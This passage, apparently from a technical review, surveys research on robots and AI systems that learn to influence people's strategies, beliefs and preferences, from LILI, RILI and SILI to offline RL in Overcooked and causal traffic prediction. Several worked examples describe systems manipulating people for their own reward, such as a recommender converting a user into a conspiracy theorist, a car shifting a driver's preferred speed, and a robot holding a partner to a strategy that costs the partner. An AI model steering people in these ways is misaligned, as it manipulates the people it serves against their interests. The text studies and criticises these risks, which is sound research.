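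*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in general. Its examples are mostly recommender systems and chatbots, but the argument applies to a courteous car too. The paper adds a variable θ to the usual planning model for anything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and a person may rank the same outcomes differently under different values of θ. If no single policy is best under every value θ can reach, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

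In one example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would at first rate this at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The same thing can happen in the speed example. Suppose that after months among slow robot cars, the driver comes to prefer 20 meters per second to 30. Following a robot at 20, the driver loses nothing by their new preferences but 100 by their old ones. A courtesy term that uses the new preferences does not penalize the robot, and the robot's own reward rises from −50 to −25, so it benefits from having changed the driver's preferences.

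Keeping the original reward function doesn't solve the problem either. With λ = 1, a robot that still believes the driver prefers 30 will travel at 25. The driver then goes 22.5, faster than they now want to, and loses 12.5 by their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which a system holds people to wishes they have since given up.

They compared eight ways of choosing which preferences count. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or restricted the system so much that it could do very little. Their most protective rule requires every version of the person to be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. In the speed example, the original driver already gets the best possible reward when the robot stays at 30, so the rule forbids any slowdown that this driver would notice.

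Such a rule also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Carroll and colleagues assume that an inactive option exists, but acknowledge that it can be hard to define in practice. For a car in traffic, it might mean staying off the road, helping the driver or holding its speed. Sun and colleagues had already found that these three baselines give different answers.

The objection is weak for a single merge, where the driver's annoyance may change but their preferred speed probably won't. It is stronger when the same people meet robot cars every day. The courteous car plans only a second ahead, so it wouldn't plan to change anyone's preferences over several months, but it could do so by accident. If engineers then learned new reward functions from recordings of those drivers, 20 meters per second would look like the speed people want.

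## 2020–2023: learning how a partner's strategy changes

The planners of 2016 to 2019 predicted people's behavior with formulas that researchers wrote by hand, though some of the numbers in them came from recordings. This can work for a single merge, but it works less well when a person meets the same robot every day and remembers what it did last time.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down near roadworks to make the driver behind slow down too. The driver slows down the first time, but if they saw no reason for it, they may drive around the car the next time. A planner with a fixed formula for the driver's behavior would still predict that they will brake.

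The adaptability model of Nikolaidis and colleagues had a similar gap, since it left out partners who learn that the robot gives way if they hold out. A designer could add a rule for each such effect but still not know which rules a particular person follows. From 2020, some roboticists had the robot learn the rules from data instead.

### Predicting the next strategy from the last encounter

Xie and colleagues called their method LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. It predicts a partner's *strategy*, the high-level choice that shapes their actions during one interaction, such as following the car or passing it. The partner keeps one strategy z throughout an interaction and may change it before the next. The rule for these changes is the partner's *strategy dynamics*:

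z_next = g(z, τ)

Here τ is the robot's record of its own states, actions and rewards during the interaction. The robot cannot observe z or g, but τ often contains enough information about z for LILI to predict the next strategy from τ alone.

A neural network called the *encoder* does this. It takes in τ and outputs eight numbers that stand for the partner's next strategy. Nobody can tell the robot whether the numbers are right, because the true strategy is hidden. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the encoder together with a second network, the *decoder*. The decoder takes these eight numbers and the robot's state s and action a at one moment of the next interaction, and predicts the reward r and the state that follow. Training adjusts both networks to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

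maximize Σ log p(s_next, r | s, a, encoder(τ_previous))

For example, if a robot goalkeeper's opponent is about to shoot left, moving left will earn a reward and moving right won't. The decoder can predict these rewards only if the eight numbers contain the direction of the shot, so training pushes the encoder to include it.

The robot learns how to act by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and shifting toward those that earn more reward. A simpler version of LILI, labeled "no influence", maximizes only the reward from the current interaction. The full version maximizes the sum over all interactions:

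R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …

R_1 is the total reward from the first interaction, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Made-up numbers for the roadworks example show why this makes influence worthwhile. Suppose braking sharply in front of a driver who is following gives the car a reward of 10, but the driver passes at the next meeting, which gives the car 0, and then goes back to following. Braking gently gives 6, and the driver keeps following. A car that considers one meeting at a time brakes sharply whenever the driver is following, and averages 5 per meeting. A car that adds up the rewards from all the meetings does better by braking gently, as long as γ is above two thirds. It gives up 4 points now to keep the driver in a *predictable mode*, a strategy that the driver sticks to and that lets the car forecast their actions.

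LILI never estimates what the partner wants, so designers don't have to write a reward function for people. But this also removes one way to restrain the robot. The courtesy term of 2018 subtracted the human driver's loss from the car's reward, and a robot using LILI can't calculate that loss from the eight unlabeled numbers that represent its partner's strategy.

### Four simulations and a game of air hockey

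Xie and colleagues tested LILI in four simulations, but the robot could benefit from influence in only one. In that simulation, the robot chased a hidden target on a circle and lost more reward the farther it was from the target. Before each new round, the target moved 0.2 radians clockwise if the robot had finished the last round inside the circle, or counterclockwise if it had finished outside. The no-influence version learned to reach the target precisely, wherever it went. The full version learned to stop short of the target in some rounds and overshoot it in others, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point. It earned almost as much reward as a robot that knew where the target was.

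In another simulation, a spacecraft had to land on a pad that switched sides every round. In the remaining two, a car had to pass another car that blocked whichever lane it had used last time. In these tasks, all the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, so it only had to predict them. LILI learned to do so, while soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method with no model of the partner, succeeded at best about half the time.

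The researchers also made the circle target harder to predict. LILI coped fairly well with random variation in the target's steps, but it did worse when the target's move depended on many past rounds, even though the encoder received all of them. The average reward was −0.72 when only the last round mattered, −1.74 with five rounds and −4.49 with eleven, not far above soft actor-critic's −5.16. Xie and colleagues expected people to rely on only a few recent encounters.

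Next, two robot arms played air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, and after each shot it chose a new direction away from where the blocker had ended up. The blocker earned 1 point for a block and an extra point if the block was on the left. Over the last 100 shots, LILI blocked 91 percent and soft actor-critic blocked 44 percent. The full version of LILI also got the striker to shoot left 41 percent of the time, while the no-influence version faced equal numbers of shots in all three directions. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most 50 percent of its shots could go left.

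The opponent in this experiment was a robot that followed a written rule. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten people, but pandemic restrictions delayed their access to the laboratory, and in a pilot the full version proved too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shot was slightly off. It presumably also used edge blocks to steer the striker, whose next aim depended on which side of the blocker the puck had gone.

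Only the no-influence version of LILI was tested against a human, an expert who also aimed away from the previous block. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for soft actor-critic. This is some evidence that LILI can anticipate a person's changes of strategy, but it comes from one player and doesn't show that LILI can influence people.

### Partners who follow different rules

LILI learns a single rule g and applies it to everyone. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) shows how this fails when a robot pushes four colored blocks across a table for a person to stack. The nearest block goes at the bottom if the person builds from the bottom up and at the top if they build from the top down, so the same push can produce the tower in either order.

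Robustly Influencing Latent Intent gives the encoder the last several interactions instead of one. If the robot has recently earned high rewards by pushing the purple block closest, the partner is probably building in a way that makes this push successful. The encoder can thus represent several patterns of strategy change and infer which one the current partner follows.

For a new partner, a variant called RILI-Transfer keeps its learned policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder, so the robot doesn't have to relearn how to push a block. The robot selects a varied set of its past movements, uses the decoder to predict how much reward each would earn with this partner, and carries out the one with the highest prediction.

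Eighteen people each built 35 towers with a real robot arm. The robot's reward increased with each block in the right place, but nobody told the participants which tower was the target. The researchers compared RILI-Transfer with SILI, a 2021 extension of LILI that also rewards the robot for keeping its partner's strategy fixed. After training both on four simulated building rules, they asked six participants to build from the top down, six from the middle out, and six from the ends in, a rule the robot had not been trained on.

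RILI-Transfer earned significantly more reward than SILI over the last five towers (F(1, 88) = 72.06, p < 0.001). SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, so participants stacked them more or less at random. The test's 88 degrees of freedom suggest that it counted each of the 90 towers as a separate observation. This would overstate the certainty, since the towers came from only 18 people. The study is good evidence that a robot can work out which rule a person is following and use it. Because the researchers assigned the rules, it doesn't show that people stick to one rule when left to themselves.

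### Separating the strategy from the rule

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, extended RILI by splitting the prediction into steps:

z = strategy encoder(τ)

p = dynamics encoder(the last four z)

z_next = predictor(p, z, τ)

The new quantity p stands for the partner's rule. In a game of tag, for instance, a player's last four hiding places may show that they always move clockwise, while the current one alone doesn't reveal where they will go next. The policy also accounts for how uncertain these predictions are, so the robot can choose a safer action when it doesn't know what the partner will do.

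Twenty-two people played this game on a screen against RILI and LILI, which both started with no experience. Participants chose hiding places around a circle, and the robot tried to reach them without seeing where they were. In early trials everyone had moved to the point opposite the robot, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle. Over 15,000 rounds with each method, RILI caught people 37 percent more often than LILI.

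Parekh and Losey also measured influence directly. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it benefited when people hid there. A robot with no influence would find them there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001). But if everyone played for about equally long, each person contributed about 680 rounds per method, so those last 1,000 rounds came from only two people. The evidence that RILI steers people is therefore much narrower than the evidence that it catches them more often.

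In a second study, each of 11 people built a tower one block at a time beside a robot arm that built its own, and the robot tried to choose the same color as the person. RILI and LILI had both been trained on 10,000 rounds with simulated partners that copied the robot, avoided its last choice or ignored it. Each participant then played 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 participants. LILI reached for the middle block 87 percent of the time, which kept it fairly close to whatever the person picked. The researchers had asked participants to settle on a pattern and keep to it, so the study again tested how well the robot recognized a stable rule.

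### Learning influence from recorded games

RILI needed thousands of rounds to learn tag, more than most people would play with a real robot. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead used recordings of people playing with each other. In their simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, two players share a kitchen, put ingredients in a pot, and plate and deliver the soup.

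*Offline* reinforcement learning uses recorded play to estimate how much future reward each action leads to, without trying any new actions. It can do this even for combinations of actions that nobody has played. Suppose one recording shows a player putting a plate on the counter, and another shows someone picking up a nearby plate and serving soup with it. Both include a moment when a plate is lying near a player, so the method passes the value of the served soup back to that moment, and from there to putting the plate down. It also lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support, because it can't test them.

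For the first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 ordinary games and five in which one player secretly earned extra for moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring so that soup counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it was made only from tomatoes. Ten people played with an agent trained offline on these recordings, with two agents that imitated the recordings, and with one trained in a simulator. The offline agent scored highest. In one game it passed its partner a plate by leaving it beside them, which nobody in the recordings had done, and the partner dropped an onion and served the soup.

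The second experiment added an encoder that re-estimates the partner's strategy during a game, whereas LILI assumes the strategy changes only between interactions. Tomato soup again counted double. The agent blocked its partner's way to the onions, then went back to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes. With the same ten people, it scored higher than both an offline version of LILI and an agent that used the recent history without separately estimating strategy.

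Hong and colleagues also paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and all the agents scored about the same. This is strong evidence that the advantage came from changing what people did, because an agent that was simply better at cooking would have kept its lead. The researchers also cite much higher scores in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because players have to gather and cook the first soup before they can deliver anything.

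The agent improved the joint score because it knew that tomatoes were worth more. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same means to make people perform worse, and they want future agents to account for their own uncertainty.

### Teaching someone how a robot moves

A person's behavior may also change because they come to understand the robot better. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people who steer a robot arm and at first misjudge how it will respond. They describe a person's understanding by a set of numbers θ_H, such as how far they think the arm drifts to one side. After each movement, the person updates it:

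θ_H,next = L(θ_H at the start, everything seen and done so far)

The researchers represented the learning rule L with a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. To train it, they assumed that people choose nearly the best command for the arm they believe they are controlling, so a poor command indicates a mistaken belief. They approximated the arm's movement with linear equations and the person's reward with a quadratic function, which gave a formula for the best command under any belief.

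The robot plans with θ_H as part of the state. It blends its own command equally with the person's, and in the teaching task its reward is:

R_R = −(error in θ_H)² − (change made to the person's command)²

This rewards the robot for correcting the person's understanding with as little interference as possible. LILI could not have such a goal, because nobody knows what values its eight numbers should have.

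A robot may teach best by exaggerating. Suppose a robot arm lags by 2 centimeters, and a person who expects no lag corrects their estimate after each movement by 30 percent of the error they observe. After two ordinary movements, they expect a lag of about 1 centimeter. If the robot makes the lag look like 4 centimeters both times, they expect 2.04 centimeters, which is almost right, and the robot can stop exaggerating.

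Twelve people provided the training data by learning to steer the arm without help. Ten others then used hand gestures to guide it around a diamond-shaped path. Each made three one-minute attempts with a teaching robot and three with a non-teaching one, and the drift was in a different direction for each robot. Their own commands were significantly closer to the ideal ones with the teaching robot, which had exaggerated the drift early on (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). This supports the idea that a robot can speed up learning over a few minutes, but it does not show that the skill lasts. All the participants had technical backgrounds.

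Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot that changes what people want. A simulated person tried to put an object in a tray without noticing that the tray was too full. The robot had no explicit reward for changing the person's mind, only for getting the object to the right tray with little intervention. Even so, it pushed hard at the beginning, because a person who adopted its goal would need less help later. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed kept working against the person and eventually gave up. As in the table-carrying studies, the designers assumed that the robot's goal was better than the person's.

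### Changing strategies, fixed rules

All of these methods let a person's strategy or understanding change, but they assume that the rule behind the changes is fixed or resembles rules from training. LILI learns one rule, while RILI handles several if the partner keeps to one long enough for the robot to recognize it. Hong and colleagues rely on people reacting as the recorded players did, and Tian and colleagues apply a rule fitted to 12 people to everyone else.

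In the lag example, a person who corrects 80 percent of the error each time would expect a lag of 3.84 centimeters after the two exaggerated movements. Their estimate would start 2 centimeters too low and end almost as far too high, because the robot planned for a slower learner.

Parekh and Losey tested how much variation RILI can handle in the circle simulation. When the partner had a 1 percent chance of switching rules after each round, RILI earned nearly as much as a robot that knew the partner's strategy. At 20 percent, its reward was clearly lower, though still above LILI's. They also surveyed people online about ways to evade the robot and programmed four new rules from the answers. RILI did badly against these at first and recovered over 1,000 rounds. In the tower studies, it had only 30 or 35 rounds with each person.

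They also derived a limit on how badly RILI should do with new partners. If costs run from 0 to 1 and the robot has met N partners with different rules, then with probability 1 − δ:

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost so far + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

D measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates from their starting point. Even if D were zero, a 95 percent guarantee would add 0.49 to the cost after 10 partners and 0.26 after 40, so the limit is loose with as few people as these studies had. The guarantee also requires new partners to come from the same population as the earlier ones. In experiments from 2023 onward, people's rules shifted as they got used to a robot, so even a familiar partner may no longer fit that population.

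## 2021: rewarding a robot for keeping its partner's strategy fixed

A robot using LILI keeps its partner to one strategy only if it discovers that doing so earns more reward later. To discover this, it has to learn how the partner's strategy changes and how best to respond to each strategy, which can take a lot of experience. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding the robot directly when its partner's strategy stays the same.

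In the paper's example, a ball falls exactly between two beach volleyball players, and it isn't obvious who should go for it. One player could study how the other's habits change over many points, but it is easier to step back every time so that the teammate knows to take those balls.

### The stability reward

Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), takes over LILI's encoder, which predicts the partner's next strategy z from the robot's record of the last interaction. It then compares consecutive strategies. Two of them are *pairwise stable* if the distance d between them is below a small threshold ε:

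d(z_next, z) < ε

The robot never observes the true strategies, so its reward uses the encoder's predictions:

R_stable = −d(z, z_previous)

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the robot is rewarded only for its task, and at 1 only for keeping its partner's strategy fixed. As in LILI, the robot maximizes the sum of its rewards over all interactions.

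Wang and colleagues measured the distance in three ways. The first is the straight-line distance between two sets of numbers from the encoder. The second sorts strategies into categories and counts any change of category as a distance of 1. This gave a more consistent signal, because it is easier to tell whether two strategies belong to the same category than to measure how far apart they are. The third, used in one environment, takes whether the strategy had changed directly from the simulation.

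The encoder's only inputs are the robot's own states, actions and rewards, so the robot can detect a change in its partner's strategy only if the change affects those. If a person starts carrying boxes with the other hand and the boxes arrive just as before, the robot cannot detect the new strategy.

### Why a fixed strategy is easier to learn against

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that an action taken in the same state always has the same chance of leading to each outcome. A partner with a hidden, changing strategy breaks this assumption. The robot may earn a reward for moving left today but not tomorrow, without being able to see what changed.

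Suppose a partner hides at one of three evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and the robot loses reward equal to its distance from the partner. If the robot has no idea which point the partner chose, it loses 1.15 on average by going to one of them and 1 by waiting in the center. A robot that learns from average results will therefore wait in the center.

If the partner always hides at the same point, the robot can learn to go there by trial and error, and its penalty falls to nearly zero. It doesn't need to know what the strategy is or how strategies change, because the strategy has become a fixed part of the environment. It also needs to learn only one good response instead of one for each strategy.

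In the circle task that Wang and colleagues used, the simulated partner moved to the next point whenever the robot finished inside the circle and stayed put when the robot finished outside. A robot that waits in the middle because it can't predict the partner therefore keeps the partner moving. The stability reward rewards the robot for finishing outside, even before it has learned to reach the target.

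### Seven simulated partners

Wang and colleagues tested SILI in seven simulated environments, with β set to 0.5. In each, the partner followed a written rule, and the robot could keep the partner's strategy fixed by its actions.

| Environment | Robot's task | What kept the strategy fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 3 targets | Get close to a hidden target | Finishing outside the circle |
| Circle, 8 targets | Same | Same |
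| Circle, any position | Same | Same |
| Circle, unequal targets | Same, but starting nearer two unstable targets | Same, at a stable target farther away |
| Driving | Pass a slower car without a collision | Moving to the left lane early |
| Robot arm | Reach the object the partner has chosen | Finishing with the hand above a set height |
| Speaker and listener | Go to the place that the partner's message refers to | Going near the speaker |

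The baselines were LILI, soft actor-critic, a version of SILI with β set to 1, and an oracle that received the partner's true strategy. SILI earned about as much task reward as the oracle overall and significantly more than the other methods.

In the driving task, both cars approached a hazard in the middle of three lanes and had to move over. If the robot car moved left early enough, the other car moved right the next time. Otherwise, the other car cut into whichever lane the robot car had last used to pass. A robot car that always moved left early therefore kept the other car moving right. Only SILI learned to avoid all collisions.

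When the targets were unequal, SILI gave up the two nearby targets that kept changing and settled for the stable one. The other methods still pursued the nearby targets, so they never learned to keep the partner's strategy fixed.

The most surprising result came from the listener's task, where SILI beat the oracle by a wide margin. The speaker could see which of three places was correct and sent a message, but the code linking messages to places could change, even during an interaction. The oracle knew which code was in use but still had to learn what each message meant in each code. If each place has its own message, there are six possible codes and 18 meanings to learn, whereas a listener who keeps the speaker to one code needs to learn only three.

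To do this, the robot had to make a detour past the speaker, away from the places it was trying to reach. SILI learned the detour after about 250 interactions. LILI found it after about 1,250, but its task reward dropped at the same time, and it didn't keep making the detour. The stability reward helped SILI continue despite that early drop. The simulation also helped SILI by reporting every change of strategy, which it did only in this environment.

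These results are good evidence that the stability reward can speed up learning when the robot can keep its partner's strategy fixed, but they don't show how often this is possible with real partners.

### Stability and surprise

One more baseline in these tests came from *surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning*, a method that Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, developed for unstable environments in general. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of how probable the new state is, given the states it has seen so far in the episode:

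r = log p(new state | earlier states)

The agent may accept some surprise now to reach more familiar states later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. The robot meets unfamiliar states while building, but much steadier ones once it is inside. Their agents learned to clear rows in Tetris and avoid fireballs in the shooting game *Doom* without any task reward.

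Unlike *SMiRL*, which compares each state with the whole history, SILI compares each strategy only with the one before. Wang and colleagues chose this comparison because a partner may switch back and forth between a few familiar strategies. None of those strategies is surprising by itself, but the switching makes the partner hard to work with.

Suppose a partner can go left or right, and a surprise reward scores each choice by how often it has come up so far, starting both counts at one. The table compares the total of this reward over 100 interactions with that of SILI's stability reward, which here subtracts 1 each time the partner changes strategy.

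| Partner's behavior | Surprise reward | Stability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | −4.6 | 0 |
| Left 50 times, then right 50 times | −71.4 | −1 |
| Left and right in turn | −71.4 | −99 |

The surprise reward depends only on how often each choice came up, so it gives one change of habit the same score as constant switching. In the experiments, the surprise-minimizing baseline often failed to stabilize the partner consistently, though it measured surprise over states rather than strategies.

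But the pairwise reward has a weakness, which the last row also illustrates. Someone who strictly alternates between left and right is completely predictable, and a robot that had learned the pattern could match every move, but SILI would still penalize every change. It rewards the robot for keeping its partner's behavior constant, which makes prediction easier, rather than for being able to predict the partner.

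*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) also uses surprise minimization, adding a surprise term to the reward of a system that influences people's energy use. Reducing surprise there means making people's energy use vary less from day to day. The paper presents this as desirable for people, because they don't have to make sense of an unstable system, and suggests it may also make the system's learning easier.

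### What a high stability weight gives up

The cost of insisting on a fixed strategy depends on how well the robot could have followed a changing one. Suppose a steady partner yields a task reward of 6 in each interaction. A partner who keeps changing yields 10 if the robot guesses the new strategy correctly, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it doesn't. Each change costs 1 in stability. The robot then compares:

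steady partner: (1 − β) · 6

changing partner: (1 − β) · 10p − β

| Chance of guessing right, p | Average task reward, changing partner | Robot prefers the steady partner when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | β has any value |
| 0.7 | 7 | β is above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | β is above 0.75 |
| 1 | 10 | β is above 0.8 |

At p = 0.5, the steady partner is better for the task anyway, so the stability reward only encourages what the robot should do. At p = 1, the robot can follow every change and earn 10 points of task reward. But if β is 0.9, it scores the steady partner at 0.6 and the changing one at 0.1, so it keeps its partner steady and earns 4 points less task reward in every interaction.

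In general, the robot will give up as much as β/(1 − β) points of task reward to avoid one change, which is 1 point at β = 0.5 and 9 points at β = 0.9. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the task reward. If a designer multiplied the rewards of 6 and 10 by ten without changing the stability penalty, the threshold for β at p = 0.7 would rise from 0.5 to 0.91. A weight that works in one task may therefore be far too high or too low in another.

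Wang and colleagues varied β in the circle task with three targets. The robot learned to keep its partner's strategy fixed when β was at least 0.4, and it earned the most task reward when β was between 0.4 and 0.8. But all three targets were equally good for the robot, so it lost nothing by staying with one. The experiment therefore couldn't reveal the loss in the example above, where a robot with β at 0.8 would give up as many as 4 points to prevent a change.

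Wang and colleagues also suggest starting with a high β and lowering it over time, so that the robot first steadies its partner and then focuses on the task. This would help in the example if p rose as β fell. But the robot learns to predict changes by experiencing them, and it experiences few while it keeps its partner's strategy fixed. Its p may still be 0.5 when β reaches zero, and it would then stay with the steady mode because it never learned to do better. Wang and colleagues count the reduced need for exploration as a benefit of stabilizing, but that holds only if the strategies the robot never explores are no better than the one it has settled on.

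The stability reward discourages a single improvement much less. Suppose the partner switches once from a mode worth 6 to one worth 10 and then keeps to it, and the robot already knows how to respond. With β at 0.9, the switch reduces the robot's reward by 0.9 once and adds 0.4 in every interaction, so the total gain exceeds the loss by the third. The robot loses the most reward when it keeps a partner's strategy fixed even though the partner works best by changing often.

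### When stabilizing costs the robot nothing

Wang and colleagues state a condition under which stabilizing shouldn't reduce the task reward in the long run. Write V*(s, z) for the most the robot can expect to earn from starting state s when its partner uses strategy z. There must be a strategy z_k at which the robot can hold its partner, and for every other strategy z:

V*(s, z_k) ≥ V*(s, z)

The strategy that the robot holds its partner to must be at least as good for the robot as any other. Most of the paper's environments met this condition by design, because every strategy was worth the same to the robot. The example with rewards of 6 and 10 does not meet it.

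The condition also fails in the circle task with unequal targets, because the stable target was farther away and the robot's reward fell with distance. SILI still did better than the methods that chased the nearer targets. So stabilizing the partner's strategy can help even when the condition fails, provided the robot would otherwise do badly at following its partner.

The condition can also hold when stabilizing the partner's strategy lowers the robot's reward. V* describes the robot's best response to a strategy, but that response may not keep the partner on that strategy. The listener, for instance, had to make a detour to do so. Suppose every strategy is worth 10, so the condition holds, and the detour reduces the reward by 2. The robot then earns 8 per interaction by keeping the partner's strategy fixed, while a robot that skips the detour and guesses changes correctly 90 percent of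 the time would earn 9.

A more serious gap is that V* measures only the robot's reward. Take a partner with two possible strategies:

| Partner's strategy | Robot's best reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 8 |

Strategy A meets the condition, so by this standard a robot that keeps its partner on it loses nothing. But the partner loses 6 so that the robot can gain 1. If both strategies were worth 10 to the robot, the condition would allow either, and the robot might settle on whichever was easier to keep fixed. SILI, like LILI, never estimates what the partner wants, so it can't distinguish these cases.

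The best argument for ignoring the partner's reward is that a stable strategy often helps both sides. Wang and colleagues point out that many situations have several equally good arrangements, and that partners may switch between them only because nothing favors one over another. Two volleyball players who both want to win benefit from settling who takes the ball, whoever it is. The argument is weaker when the arrangements are equally good only for the robot. A worker might change position because their back hurts, and a robot that discouraged the change would make its own task easier but leave the worker worse off.

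The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the simulated partners had no rewards of their own. They followed their rules whether or not the result would have suited a person.

### Partners who won't hold still

Every partner in the 2021 tests followed a rule that let the robot keep the partner's strategy fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible, and they left tests with people to future work.

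Later simulations by Parekh and Losey included partners who changed strategy whatever the robot did. In one version of the circle task, each partner moved around the circle by a constant step, so the robot could not hold the partner still but could predict every move if it knew the step size. RILI did well even though a partner with a different step size arrived about once every 100 interactions, but SILI did only about as well as a robot that always went to the middle.

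In another version, the robot met partners who followed four rules in random order, including the rule from the 2021 circle task that lets it hold the partner still. SILI did significantly worse than RILI with all four, so the lack of a stable response can't be the whole explanation. Like LILI, SILI assumes a single rule, so the mixture probably kept it from learning how to stabilize any of these partners.

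The only published test of SILI with people appears to be the tower study by Parekh and colleagues. SILI's rewards fluctuated and people built haphazard towers with it, which suggests that it neither performed well nor kept its partner's behavior steady. This is only modest evidence against using SILI with people, because the researchers were testing their own rival method and told each participant which rule to follow. They also didn't test SILI without the stability reward, so we can't tell whether that reward or the single-rule assumption caused the poor results.

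No test with people seems to have measured whether a stability reward makes a person's strategy steadier. The driving study by Sagheb and colleagues examined influence over repeated encounters and recorded participants' progress, the robot's reward and collisions.

Parekh and Losey left SILI out of their own studies with people for two reasons. LILI had done better in pilot tests with simulated partners, and SILI tries to keep a partner's strategy constant, while their tasks required strategies that kept changing. In their game of tag, a player who always hid in the same place would soon be caught, so people had good reason to resist being held to one strategy.

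## 2021–2025: guarding against people who do not respond as predicted

A planner that influences people gives up some reward up front for a response that may not come. In the earlier speed example, the robot car slows by 10 meters per second because its model of human behavior predicts that the driver behind will slow by 5. Slowing down loses the robot 25 points, and the predicted response is worth 75. The robot still loses the 25 points if the driver responds less than predicted.

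| Driver slows by | As a share of the robot's change | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as predicted) | 0.50 | −50 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | −81.25 |
| 1.34 | 0.13 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | −125 |

The robot would score −100 by staying at its preferred speed, and the plan beats that only if the driver's speed changes by more than about 0.13 of the robot's change. That leaves a wide margin for error. If some drivers respond as predicted and the rest ignore the robot, slowing by 10 still scores higher on average than staying at the preferred speed, as long as more than a third respond.

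The margin is much narrower when a wrong prediction means a near-collision. In the made-up merge, moving in scores 5 if the driver brakes and −10 if the driver holds speed, so it is worthwhile only if the driver brakes more than two thirds of the time.

### Mistaking correlation for influence

A planner can get such a probability from a neural network trained on recorded traffic instead of from a driver's reward function. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, built a network that takes in the scene and one vehicle's future path, then predicts what the others will do:

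P(u_H | x, u_R)

They trained it on 19 million driving scenes, using each vehicle's actual path as u_R. Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, knowing one vehicle's future path reduced the average error in predicting the other's by 10 percent.

Knowing one vehicle's path can improve a network's prediction for another, but this does not necessarily mean that the first vehicle influenced the second. Tolstaya and colleagues turned this improvement into an "interactivity score", which measures how much the prediction changes. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied a similar measure to a public set of recordings. The prediction changed by more than a set amount for 73 percent of vehicle pairs in the scenes chosen for interaction, compared with 48 percent in ordinary scenes. The paper presents this as evidence that the chosen scenes contain more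 vehicles influencing each other.

But when two cars slow down side by side for a red light, each car's motion also helps predict the other's. Tolstaya and colleagues found such a pair among their examples and acknowledged that the network doesn't separate correlation from causation. Their score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which driver reacted to which.

This matters when a planner uses the network to choose a merge. Suppose drivers in the lane yield half the time, whatever the merging car does. Merging drivers watch whether the other driver is yielding, and move in 90 percent of the time if so and 10 percent if not. In the recordings where the merging car moved in, the other driver had therefore yielded 90 percent of the time.

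A network trained on these recordings predicts a 90 percent chance that the other driver will yield if the car moves in, so the planner scores the merge at 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. But a car that moves in without waiting for a sign of yielding will find a yielding driver only half the time, so its average score is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5. The planner's score is too high because it treats merging as the cause of yielding, when the cars in the recordings merged because the other driver was yielding.

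Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, proposed predicting a different quantity:

P(u_H | x, do(u_R))

The "do", from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that the car follows u_R regardless of what anyone else does. The ordinary conditional probability instead describes a driver who has hints about what the car will do. In effect, it brings back the 2016 assumption that drivers know the car's plan in advance, though the assumption now comes from the training data instead of being written down by a designer.

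Tang and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two simulated cars 15 meters from the point where their paths crossed. The human-driven car was traveling at 8 meters per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally have yielded. Tang's team had it accelerate hard instead. The conditional prediction was that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the team simulated the maneuver, the driver sometimes didn't yield, or braked much later than predicted, and some runs ended in a collision.

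### Testing a predictor for advance knowledge

Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, an existing prediction network, on recorded drives. They split the robot car's next six seconds of motion into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of other vehicles' motion in the first two seconds. Only the first part should have helped, because real drivers can't react to something the car hasn't done yet.

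The three parts contributed 0.033, 0.012 and 0.011 to the improvement in position error at the end of those two seconds. The last two parts, which came from what the robot car did later, therefore made up about 40 percent of the improvement. When the researchers blocked the input that carried information about these later actions, the contributions of those two parts fell to zero on average.

The next table shows how much each version improved on a network that had no access to the robot car's path.

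| Measure of accuracy | Original network | Later information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Average position, best of six guesses | 6.9% | 6.9% |
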